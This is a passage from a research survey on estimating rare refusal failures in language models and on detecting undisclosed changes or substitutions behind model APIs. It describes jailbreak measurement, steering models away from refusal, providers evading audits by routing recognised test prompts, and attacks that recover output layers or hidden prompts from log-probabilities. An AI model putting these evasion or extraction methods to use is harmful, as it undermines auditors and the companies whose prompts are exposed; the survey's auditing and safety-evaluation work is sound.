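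If a provider adopted this method, outsiders would learn less from repeated sampling. Whenever the check detected a refusal, users would get the same greedily decoded refusal on every attempt, whether the model had been nearly certain to refuse or close to answering. The log-probabilities would still distinguish these two cases.

### One string or a whole behaviour

With log-probabilities, a user can score a particular answer, such as a fixed refusal sentence, in a single forward pass. A string with a probability of one in a billion takes no more compute to score than a common one.

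But it would be misleading to compare one forward pass with three million samples. A harmful behaviour is a set B of strings, and its probability is the sum over all of them:

P(B | x) = Σ P(y | x), over all answers y in B

Scoring one string therefore gives only a lower bound on the behaviour's probability, as with the fixed refusal sentence. If a thousand equally likely wordings conveyed the same dangerous instructions, each would have a thousandth of their total probability. The number of possible wordings grows exponentially with length, so nobody can list them all. Repeated sampling avoids this problem because a judge can recognise the behaviour in any wording, including ones nobody anticipated.

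Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem in small transformers. They estimated how often a particular rare token would be the model's most likely next token on random inputs. One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the token, then corrected for the bias this introduced. The other fitted a probability distribution to the model's logits and extrapolated. The search methods did better, and both groups beat ordinary sampling.

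*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a later study of models with one to four layers, reports that the search often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and so gives an estimate of zero. The study covered probabilities from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Its own method moves through the model's activations in stages, each closer to producing the token, and multiplies the estimated probabilities of passing from one stage to the next.

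The best method depended on how errors were weighted. Parulekar and Liu's method generally had the smaller error when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods could do better because it tended to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias.

### Forecasting the worst query

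*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used probabilities from a small evaluation to predict failures in a much larger deployment. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. This probability can be informative even when no sampled answer shows the behaviour, because a query with a 1 per cent probability is closer to failure than one with a probability of one in a billion.

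Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, gives conditions under which the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend the line. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. Between these points −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and along the line it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 would then have a probability of at least about 0.2 per cent, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 at least about 1.7 per cent.

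For the main test, a version of Claude trained without refusals wrote queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They mostly used the log-probabilities of a fixed sentence for each substance, or of a keyword in that sentence.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight-line method.

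Jones and colleagues also tested the method on answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew at least 100 answers for each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a keyword for the substance. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. This doesn't mean that sampling makes better forecasts, because 100 samples can only measure behaviour that occurs about 1 per cent of the time or more, and the fixed sentences were often far less likely than that.

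The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), the forecast tends to be too low when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the evaluation lacks. More precise elicitation probabilities would not fix this.

### Making rare answers more common

Angell and colleagues wanted to replace the fixed sentence with an estimate for the whole behaviour. They used importance sampling, which draws answers from a less safe model q and corrects for the difference from the target model p:

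estimate = (1/k) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)

Here h is 1 if the judge considers answer yᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer with a probability of 10⁻³ under the unsafe model and 10⁻⁶ under the target counts as a thousandth of a case. To get the unsafe model, they pushed the target's hidden states away from refusal. They also made the unsafe model more like the target, for example by switching back to the target after the first few tokens.

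The importance sampling estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison excluded requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates, one of which was 5 × 10⁻¹². The method can also miss harmful answers that the unsafe model rarely produces.

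Small wording changes can matter more than any of these errors. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other users phrase the same request differently.

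Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, makes failures more common by reversing a model's safety training. Let M be the model before the training and N the model after it. ALE generates answers from a family of distributions

ln p_α = ln p_M + α(ln p_M − ln p_N) − ln Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the original, and positive values exaggerate the reversal. Suppose a failure depends on one token, with odds of 1 to 1,000 in the original model and 1 to 10,000 in the trained one. Each step of 1 in α multiplies the odds by ten, so at α = 2 they are 1 to 10.

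For longer answers, the logarithm of the failure rate follows only an approximately straight line. ALE measures the rate at one positive value of α, gets the slope from the token probabilities of the sampled failures, and extends the line back to the trained model. It also makes an importance-sampling estimate from the same answers. In 37 of 41 tests, its estimates were within a factor of three of those from direct sampling. It needed at most about 1,000 labelled answers to estimate failure rates down to about one in 100,000.

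ALE needs the full next-token distributions of both models. Angell and colleagues' method needs the weights, though they suggest a future version might need only output distributions and the ability to write the start of an answer. A user with text access can also make rare answers more common by raising the temperature, but they would need the answers' log-probabilities at both temperatures to convert the new count into a rate at the normal temperature.

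#### Rare events from text alone

Repeated sampling can estimate the probability of a rare event without log-probabilities when the text itself shows how close each answer came to it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of excessively long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its method, RARETRAP, keeps the prompts that draw the longest answers, generates variations on them, and repeats this with a higher threshold, which can take as few as 200 queries. If a tenth of the prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of the next group pass the second, and a fifth of the last group reach the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent.

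The probabilities apply to an artificial distribution of prompts built from another model's token vectors, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. The method would also be hard to apply to refusal, because two flat refusals look equally far from compliance, whereas a 1,000-token answer is closer to a 2,000-token limit than a 100-token answer is. A refusal score computed from log-probabilities could supply the intermediate steps between refusal and compliance.

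### Disagreement in meaning

Repeated sampling can also measure whether a model's answers agree in meaning, which token probabilities do not directly show. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and grouped answers that implied each other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' probabilities.

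Suppose the model answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" equally often. Entropy over the exact strings is ln 3, or about 1.10, while semantic entropy is 0 because all three answers mean the same thing. Token entropy also rises when only the phrasing is uncertain.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the strings. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that needs no log-probabilities, and it performed about as well. It groups sampled answers by meaning and estimates each group's probability from its share of the samples.

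Semantic entropy cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that it has an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, where models often repeat common misconceptions with confidence. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found that a safety-trained model's ten samples all fell into one group on 40 per cent of TruthfulQA's questions. Semantic entropy is 0 for every such question, so its AUROC on them is 0.5, while token entropy reached 0.603. The 40 per cent comes from grouping answers by overlapping word pairs. A different grouping method gave 79 per cent, so the result depends heavily on what counts as the same meaning.

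Like token entropy, semantic entropy does not depend on which outcome is more likely. Ten refusals with the same meaning score 0, and so do ten harmful answers with the same meaning, while nine refusals and one harmful answer score 0.325.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a paper in which an AI research system tested semantic entropy as a jailbreak detector. AI systems did nearly all the experimental design, coding and writing. On Llama and Qwen models, the detector missed 85 to 98 per cent of the cases it should have caught, and the paper attributes 73 to 97 per cent of those misses to consistent, formulaic refusals.

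The results show that semantic entropy is a poor detector of harmful prompts, but they do not measure how often it misses attacks that succeed. This makes them less damaging than they look. If a model refuses a harmful prompt every time, the attack has failed, and an alarm would serve little purpose unless the aim is to identify users with bad intentions. The test also grouped answers by the similarity of their vector representations instead of by what they implied, and small changes to the similarity threshold had large effects.

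### Asking the model whether it will refuse

Asking the model what it would do takes much less compute. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) gave four models 300 requests ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each with two paraphrases. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5, then answered the request in a new conversation.

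Gondil measured how well the predictions separated refusals from other answers with a sensitivity score:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal. The function z converts a rate to standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent would score 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56.

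| Model | d′ | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 88.9% |

Under the usual assumption of two normal distributions with equal spread, these scores correspond to AUROCs of about 0.96 to 0.99. Llama's accuracy was low despite its high sensitivity because it predicted refusal far too often. Claude Sonnet 4 also predicted refusal too often. It answered 60 requests that it had predicted it would refuse, and it failed to predict only three refusals. Overpredicting refusal is the more dangerous error for an auditor because it makes the model appear more cautious than it is.

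Sensitivity fell by 40 to 75 per cent near the safety boundary, where a model refused some versions of a request but not others. GPT-5.2's sensitivity was 1.78 on requests that it consistently answered and 0.51 (an AUROC of about 0.64) on those that it usually answered. Its stated confidence was a poor guide to its errors, 80 per cent of which came with the highest rating. Sonnet 4.5's confidence was more reliable. It gave the highest rating to 85 per cent of its predictions, and 98.3 per cent of those were correct.

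High scores on the full set do not show that models have special knowledge of themselves. Many of the requests were plainly safe or plainly harmful, so another model might have predicted the refusals just as well from the text. Comparing each model's predictions of its own refusals with another model's predictions of them would help settle this.

Gondil also concludes that behaviour is rarely ambiguous, because almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 per cent. But with one answer to each of three versions, the only possible rates are 0, 33, 67 and 100 per cent. If the model refuses a request half the time, all three answers would still match in a quarter of cases, and if it refuses 10 per cent of the time, there would be no refusals in 73 per cent of cases. A hundred answers to each request would reduce the standard error to at most 5 percentage points, enough to tell whether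 refusal rates between 40 and 60 per cent are really rare.

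## Detecting undisclosed changes to a deployed model

A refusal rate, however precisely estimated, holds only for the model that gave the answers, and providers can change what they serve without changing its name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as an undisclosed change to any part of a deployed system, including its weights, system prompt, safety classifiers and the rules that route requests between models. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All of them offered identifiers with a version or date, but only two published a central list showing which versions general names such as "gpt-5" currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model behind an identifier was the one evaluated for safety.

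Undisclosed changes to a deployed model can affect the behaviour that safety researchers measure. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that an update can also make a model refuse requests it used to answer.

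Researchers who buy access from unofficial resellers may be testing the wrong model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 187 papers that had used such services. They tested eight models at three resellers, and 11 of the 24 endpoints (each is one model served by one provider) failed a test that identifies models from their answers. In four of the 11, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised. A reseller would have little reason to make that substitution, so some of the failures may be test errors. The differences in safety results are stronger evidence of a problem. Under one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness at Google's own endpoint and about 0.67 at all three resellers.

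### One token and its log-probabilities

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a test that is cheap enough to run every hour. It sends the prompt "x" and requests a single token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Even an unchanged model returns slightly different numbers each time, because other users' requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic and successive requests may go to different hardware. The test therefore compares averages over N requests before and N requests after a possible change:

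S = (1/m) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two groups, and m is the number of different tokens that appeared. If a token is missing from a response's top-k list, the test uses the lowest log-probability on that list, since the token's real value cannot be higher.

Suppose an update raises the logit of "Sure" in the three-token example from 1 to 1.3. The log-probabilities change from −0.066, −3.066 and −4.066 to −0.082, −2.782 and −4.082, so S is about 0.105. If random variation is only a few hundredths, ten requests before the update and ten after are enough to detect the change. In sampled text, the only sign would be that "Sure" comes first 6.2 per cent of the time instead of 4.7, and establishing that difference would take thousands of samples.

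To check whether S could be due to chance, the test pools all 2N responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates S. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the original S.

#### Very small changes

To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 altered versions of each of five open models. Some versions had random noise added to their weights, and others were pruned, meaning that some of their weights were removed. The rest were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with each step using one conversation between a user and GPT-4. The fine-tuning was either ordinary or LoRA, which trains a few small added matrices instead of all the weights.

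The table compares log-probability tracking with two methods that use only text. One checks a model's accuracy on 100 algebra questions, and the other, Model Equality Testing, compares 50-token passages. All three methods used ten responses per prompt from each version of the model. For each method, the table gives the smallest share of weights that had to be pruned for it to reliably reach an AUROC of 0.9, and the cost of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

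| Method | AUROC, all changes | Smallest pruning detected | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 1 in 1,024 weights, or fewer | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 1 in 2 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking costs about a thousandth as much as Model Equality Testing. Its overall lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, so its advantages over them are its lower cost and its ability to detect the smallest changes. Judging by the token counts, the yearly costs are based on one request per prompt per hour, so a test with ten new responses would take ten hours.

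The method detected even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, although the training conversations had nothing to do with the prompt "x". Fine-tuning typically changes all the weights a little, so its effects spread beyond the training topic. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning because it changes the weights much less. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

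#### Changes in live services

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They identified 37 suspected changes at seven providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

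The monitor found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but those models may still have changed. Nobody outside the companies knew when changes had happened, so the researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false alarms. S had to exceed 1.0, meaning a typical token's probability had changed by a factor of about 2.7. It also had to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The update in the three-token example would have reached only a tenth of the first threshold. The monitor would probably also have missed a single step of fine-tuning, which the test can detect in the laboratory.

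### Tests that need only text

Most endpoints do not return log-probabilities, so other tests rely on text alone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared completions from a provider, Q, with completions of the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model, P. They defined the similarity k of two completions as the number of positions at which both have the same token, and the distance between the sources as

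D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

where E is the average, p and p′ are completions from P, and q and q′ are completions from Q. If two completions from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but one from each source agree at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For identical sources it is 0.

With about ten samples for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across changes such as less precise weights and watermarking. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The test did poorly on TinyChange, probably because many of the changes in TinyChange are so small.

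#### Prompts on the border between two tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a newer method that gets much more information from each sampled token by using "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are practically tied as the most likely output. Suppose "I" and "Sure" have equal logits and all other tokens have negligible probability. If an update raises the logit of "I" by 0.001, its probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50 to 50.025 per cent, which is too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.0001, the same update makes "I" about 22,000 times as likely as "Sure", because dividing the logits by the temperature increases the difference between them from 0.001 to 10.

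The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting almost any small change to the model grows without limit if the top tokens are tied. If one token leads, the ratio falls to zero because the model outputs that token both before and after the change. Limited numerical precision and random variation between runs make ties common enough in practice, though exact ties should almost never occur in theory.

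B3IT finds border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one output. It records 50 responses to each of five such prompts. Later it requests three more responses to each and compares the output frequencies. After a change, the model usually returns the same one of the tied tokens every time.

On a larger version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year, and 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88. B3IT's $2.20 covers 15 requests an hour and log-probability tracking's $0.14 covers one, so the two methods cost about the same per request.

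The researchers found border inputs at up to 78 per cent of 131 live endpoints. They chose only cheap endpoints, so the result is weak evidence about the most expensive models. The method also failed at two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, including the first token, so it may not work on commercial models that always hide their reasoning.

B3IT identified eight lasting changes in 23 days of daily monitoring at 53 endpoints. Together AI had announced at least one of them in its changelog, as Chauvin acknowledges in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*. It had started sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model. A researcher who didn't read the changelog could have kept publishing results under the old model's name.

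#### Whole-model substitution

Very simple questions can be enough to detect that a provider is serving a different model altogether. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose from options such as letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. They compared 50 answers to each of five questions with stored answers from a trusted endpoint. The benchmark covered 16 recent models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. Changes to settings could also trigger an alarm even if the model had not changed.

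### Providers who evade the tests

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied providers that actively hide a model substitution. A provider can begin by choosing a very similar substitute, such as a copy of the original model with its weights stored at lower precision to save memory. Text classifiers that distinguish different models with about 98 per cent accuracy did no better than guessing at telling these copies from the originals. Model Equality Testing detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, not far above its false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

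A provider can also send only some of the requests to the cheaper model. As this share shrinks, the overall distribution of answers gets closer to the real model's, so an auditor needs more samples to detect the substitution. Tests that use log-probabilities should be less affected, because every response from the substitute comes with the substitute's own log-probabilities, although averaging across responses would dilute the difference.

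The most effective way for a provider to evade an audit is to recognise the test prompts, send them to the genuine model, and send everything else to the substitute. The provider can then pass any test based on those prompts, with or without log-probabilities. An hourly request for one token after "x" is easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues reply that being caught doing this would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would, but that is an incentive rather than a technical protection. B3IT's prompts are harder to list in advance because they differ from model to model, but repeated one-token requests at temperature 0 would still stand out.

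A provider can return less information or make tests for undisclosed changes more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, but not on OpenAI's own interface. The reason is unknown, but the change made tests that need only one output token more expensive there.

Cai and colleagues conclude that log-probabilities, when available, offer stronger guarantees than text. They suggest secure hardware that can certify which model it ran for cases where proof must hold up even against a provider determined to evade detection. The provider would have to adopt this hardware.

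### From a detected change to a safety finding

These tests show that the outputs have changed, but not why, or whether refusal or harm recognition changed with them. One alarm in the log-probability study occurred when a model's tokens changed but the probabilities attached to them did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, although no new model had been deployed. The size of a change is also not a reliable guide to its effects. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained only 39 per cent of the variation in how far endpoints differed in accuracy on a coding test.

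A safety change can also occur without triggering an alarm. If a provider removed a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests, the model's response to "x" would not change. Chauvin and colleagues argue that the vast majority of realistic changes alter a model's parameters and should therefore affect the first token. This may be true of changes to the model, but safety also depends on the system around it.

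After an alarm, a researcher can narrow down the cause by repeating the test some days later to rule out a temporary fault, trying the same model at another provider, and checking the changelog. To find out whether refusals changed, the researcher needs results from before the alarm, since the old version may no longer be available. Those results should cover clearly harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and borderline requests, with many answers to each and refusal scores where the provider returns log-probabilities.

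*RADE* (2026) recommends running both a fixed set of requests and a fresh set after each update, and measuring the share whose type of outcome has changed:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

where g(x) is the outcome for request x, such as an answer or a refusal. This can reveal changes that the overall refusal rate conceals, for example when ten refusals become answers and ten answers become refusals. But it also picks up randomness. A model that refuses a request with probability p will differ from itself on two independent attempts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18 per cent at p = 0.1 and 50 per cent at p = 0.5. The researcher therefore has to know how much an unchanged model differs from itself.

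Kaplan uses this comparison to test refusal, acceptance of human oversight, and self-interest. Kaplan also measures the effect of known amounts of harmful training and, when the test finds no difference, reports how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. In Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, hidden states shifted steadily as the share rose, but the answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice until 90 per cent of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers also shifted steadily, so a follow-up should test the model in both modes.

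If a model refuses less often after a change, a researcher needs hidden states from both versions to find out whether it still recognises harm. With an open-weight model, the researcher can examine the public weights, but a detected change is a reason to doubt that the provider still serves them. With a closed model, only the provider has the hidden states. Asking each version whether a request might cause harm is a weak substitute, since Zhao and colleagues found that pushing a model towards refusal can change that answer too.

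## What providers expose and what outside researchers can infer

Outside researchers can use nearly all the methods in the earlier cases on a model with public weights. On a commercial model, which methods they can use depends on what the provider returns, and by late 2026 the companies with the strongest models returned little except text.

### What providers return in late 2026

OpenAI no longer offers log-probabilities for its most capable models. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 without support for log-probabilities or custom values of temperature and top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026). The next generation, released in November, has the same limits. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists the log-probability parameters among the settings developers must leave out of their requests.

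Some of the company's cheaper models are an exception. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says to remove these parameters only when the reasoning effort is above "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", unlike GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so they should still return log-probabilities when they answer without reasoning.

Support for log-probabilities varies across the GPT-5 series. The original GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions return an error when log-probabilities are requested. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 support them when the reasoning effort is "none", which was the default for both. Accounts of the series conflict mostly because the name "GPT-5" covers several models. For example, an article that O'Reilly republished in 2026 states that OpenAI provides no log-probabilities for GPT-5 models, which is true of the original three but not of GPT-5.1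 or GPT-5.2.

The official support didn't always work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user got up to five alternatives per token from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced a server error when the user asked for more than one. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. A second thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list whenever a developer required a fixed data format for the answer. A researcher could easily mistake these faults for a change of policy.

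| Provider and models | Log-probabilities returned | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | None | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | None | September 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra | Apparently available with reasoning off | October 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Available with reasoning off | December 2025 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | None | December 2025 |
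| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | Top 20 | 2025 |
| Google | Top 20 | 2026 |
| Anthropic | None, now or in the past | 2026 |
| xAI | Top 8 | 2025 |
| Hosts of open-weight models | From none to the top 20 | 2025 |

The entries for Google and Anthropic come from the O'Reilly article rather than the companies' own documentation. The entries for GPT-4.1, xAI and the hosts come from Chauvin and colleagues, who surveyed OpenRouter in 2025. They sent a one-token request to all 813 endpoints, and 710 responded. When they repeated the request and asked for log-probabilities, 164 of the 710 (23 per cent) returned them. Most returned the top 20, but Fireworks and Microsoft's Azure returned only five.

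That percentage is a poor measure of how much of the field outside researchers can inspect. It counts an open-weight model once for every host that serves it, and it counts obscure models as much as popular ones. It also predates most of the OpenAI models in the table.

#### Whether the numbers are the model's own

The log-probabilities an interface returns may differ from the ones the model computed. In *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, a forum user claims that OpenAI removes special tokens, such as those that end an answer or call a tool, and rescales the remaining probabilities. *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* contains a similar claim, and another that the interface masks the probability of any sampled token outside the top 20. OpenAI has not confirmed either claim.

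Rescaling would introduce limited error. If the removed tokens had a total probability of s, dividing the other probabilities by 1 − s adds −ln(1 − s) to each log-probability. At s = 0.1 this is 0.105 for every token, so the difference in log-probability between "I" and "Sure" stays the same, but a refusal probability would be about 11 per cent too high. Masking is worse for research on rare behaviour, because it hides the value when the model writes an unlikely token.

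#### The loss of temperature control

The removal of temperature settings from GPT-6 Astra matters almost as much for outsiders who have only text outputs. They cannot run B3IT, the cheapest text-only test for small model changes, because it requires sampling at a temperature of 0. They also cannot raise the temperature, which is the simplest way to make rare answers more common.

A fixed top-p could also hide rare answers. One contributor to the forum thread on GPT-5.2 claims that OpenAI's reasoning models have run at a top-p of 0.98, whatever the user requests. With that setting, the model samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.98. In the three-token example, "I" and "Sure" together reach 0.983, so "The" would never appear. Repeated sampling would still measure that service's behaviour correctly, but it would miss answers that might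 appear if the company changed the setting or served the model elsewhere.

#### A probability of a different kind

OpenAI's Decisions API also returns probabilities. It uses GPT-6 Luna to answer questions with a limited set of possible answers (OpenAI, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). In *Release*, the software developer Willison (2026) gives an example in which the service was asked whether an image contained any mammals and returned a probability of 0.0.

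A researcher could use this to ask whether a request might cause harm and cheaply get a graded answer. But the number is GPT-6 Luna's answer to a question about the request. It doesn't measure how close any model came to refusing, and it isn't evidence about GPT-6 Astra. The researcher would also need to test the number against known cases before treating 0.7 as a 70 per cent chance of harm.

### Why providers hide the numbers

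OpenAI's guides do not explain the restriction. O'Reilly's article gives distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate a stronger one, as the reason for hiding log-probabilities. Text alone gives the developer one sampled token at each position, while log-probabilities also show which other tokens the stronger model might have produced and how likely each was. Log-probabilities give auditors the same advantage over repeated sampling.

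Hiding log-probabilities makes distillation slower and more expensive, but imitators can still train on the text. The case for hiding them therefore depends on how much each additional one would speed up a competitor. The O'Reilly article acknowledges the risk but argues that developers who can't see how confident a model is may switch to open models that show log-probabilities.

#### Leaking the output layer

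Log-probabilities can also reveal part of the model itself. Chauvin and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that showed this for commercial models, *Stealing part of a production language model* by Carlini and colleagues and *Logits of API-protected LLMs leak proprietary information* by Finlayson and colleagues. The first recovered the unembedding matrix W of some models. Both found the hidden dimension D (the number of entries in a hidden state) of models whose companies had not published it.

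The leak follows from the formula z = Wh. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, h₁ and h₂, and the rows of W for "I", "Sure" and "The" were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The three logits would always be h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂. An outsider who noticed that the third logit was the sum of the first two in every response would know that only two numbers determined all three.

The same method works for a real model on a larger scale. In a table of logits with one row per prompt and one column per token, the rank stops growing at the hidden dimension, D, as prompts are added. The linear dependence among the columns then determines W up to an unknown linear transformation. Using log-probabilities instead of logits adds at most one to the rank, because they differ from the logits only by a constant subtracted from every entry in a row.

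This leak exposes only the last step of the network. W contains none of the layers that detect harm or turn it into a refusal, so a competitor who had it would still be far from having a copy of the model. But safety researchers need the same algebra to recover the final hidden state and run a linear probe on it. Anyone with enough log-probabilities to do that can also recover W, so a provider can't fully block the leak and still allow the probing.

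After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their interfaces in ways that made it harder to carry out. Returning only a short list of tokens also makes the attack harder, especially if users can't use logit bias to move other tokens onto the list.

#### Prompts, attackers and an unexplained pattern

Companies that build products on a model have reason to object to exposing log-probabilities, because these can reveal their hidden prompts. Nazir and colleagues reconstructed half of the hidden prompts they tested from next-token distributions. Attackers can also use log-probabilities to tell whether a change to a prompt has made refusal less likely, even when the model still refuses.

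None of this quite explains OpenAI's policy. If leakage were the main concern, switching reasoning off would not make log-probabilities safe to release, because W is the same either way. Concern about distillation explains the policy somewhat better, since a model is less worth imitating when it doesn't reason. The cause may also be mundane. The only explanation in an error message shown to users of the original GPT-5 was that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities.

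### Results that an outsider could repeat

The table lists which of the earlier results an outsider could reproduce at each level of access to a model. Each level from chosen-token log-probabilities down to activations includes the levels above it.

| Access to the model | Results within reach | Where outsiders have it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Refusal rates and upper bounds on rare failures; the version of semantic entropy that counts samples; Gondil's test of whether models predict their own refusals; Model Equality Testing | Nearly every commercial model, including GPT-6.2 Astra |
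| Chosen-token log-probabilities | SENTRY's jailbreak score; Kazei's comparison of average confidence in answers and refusals | GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, according to forum users |
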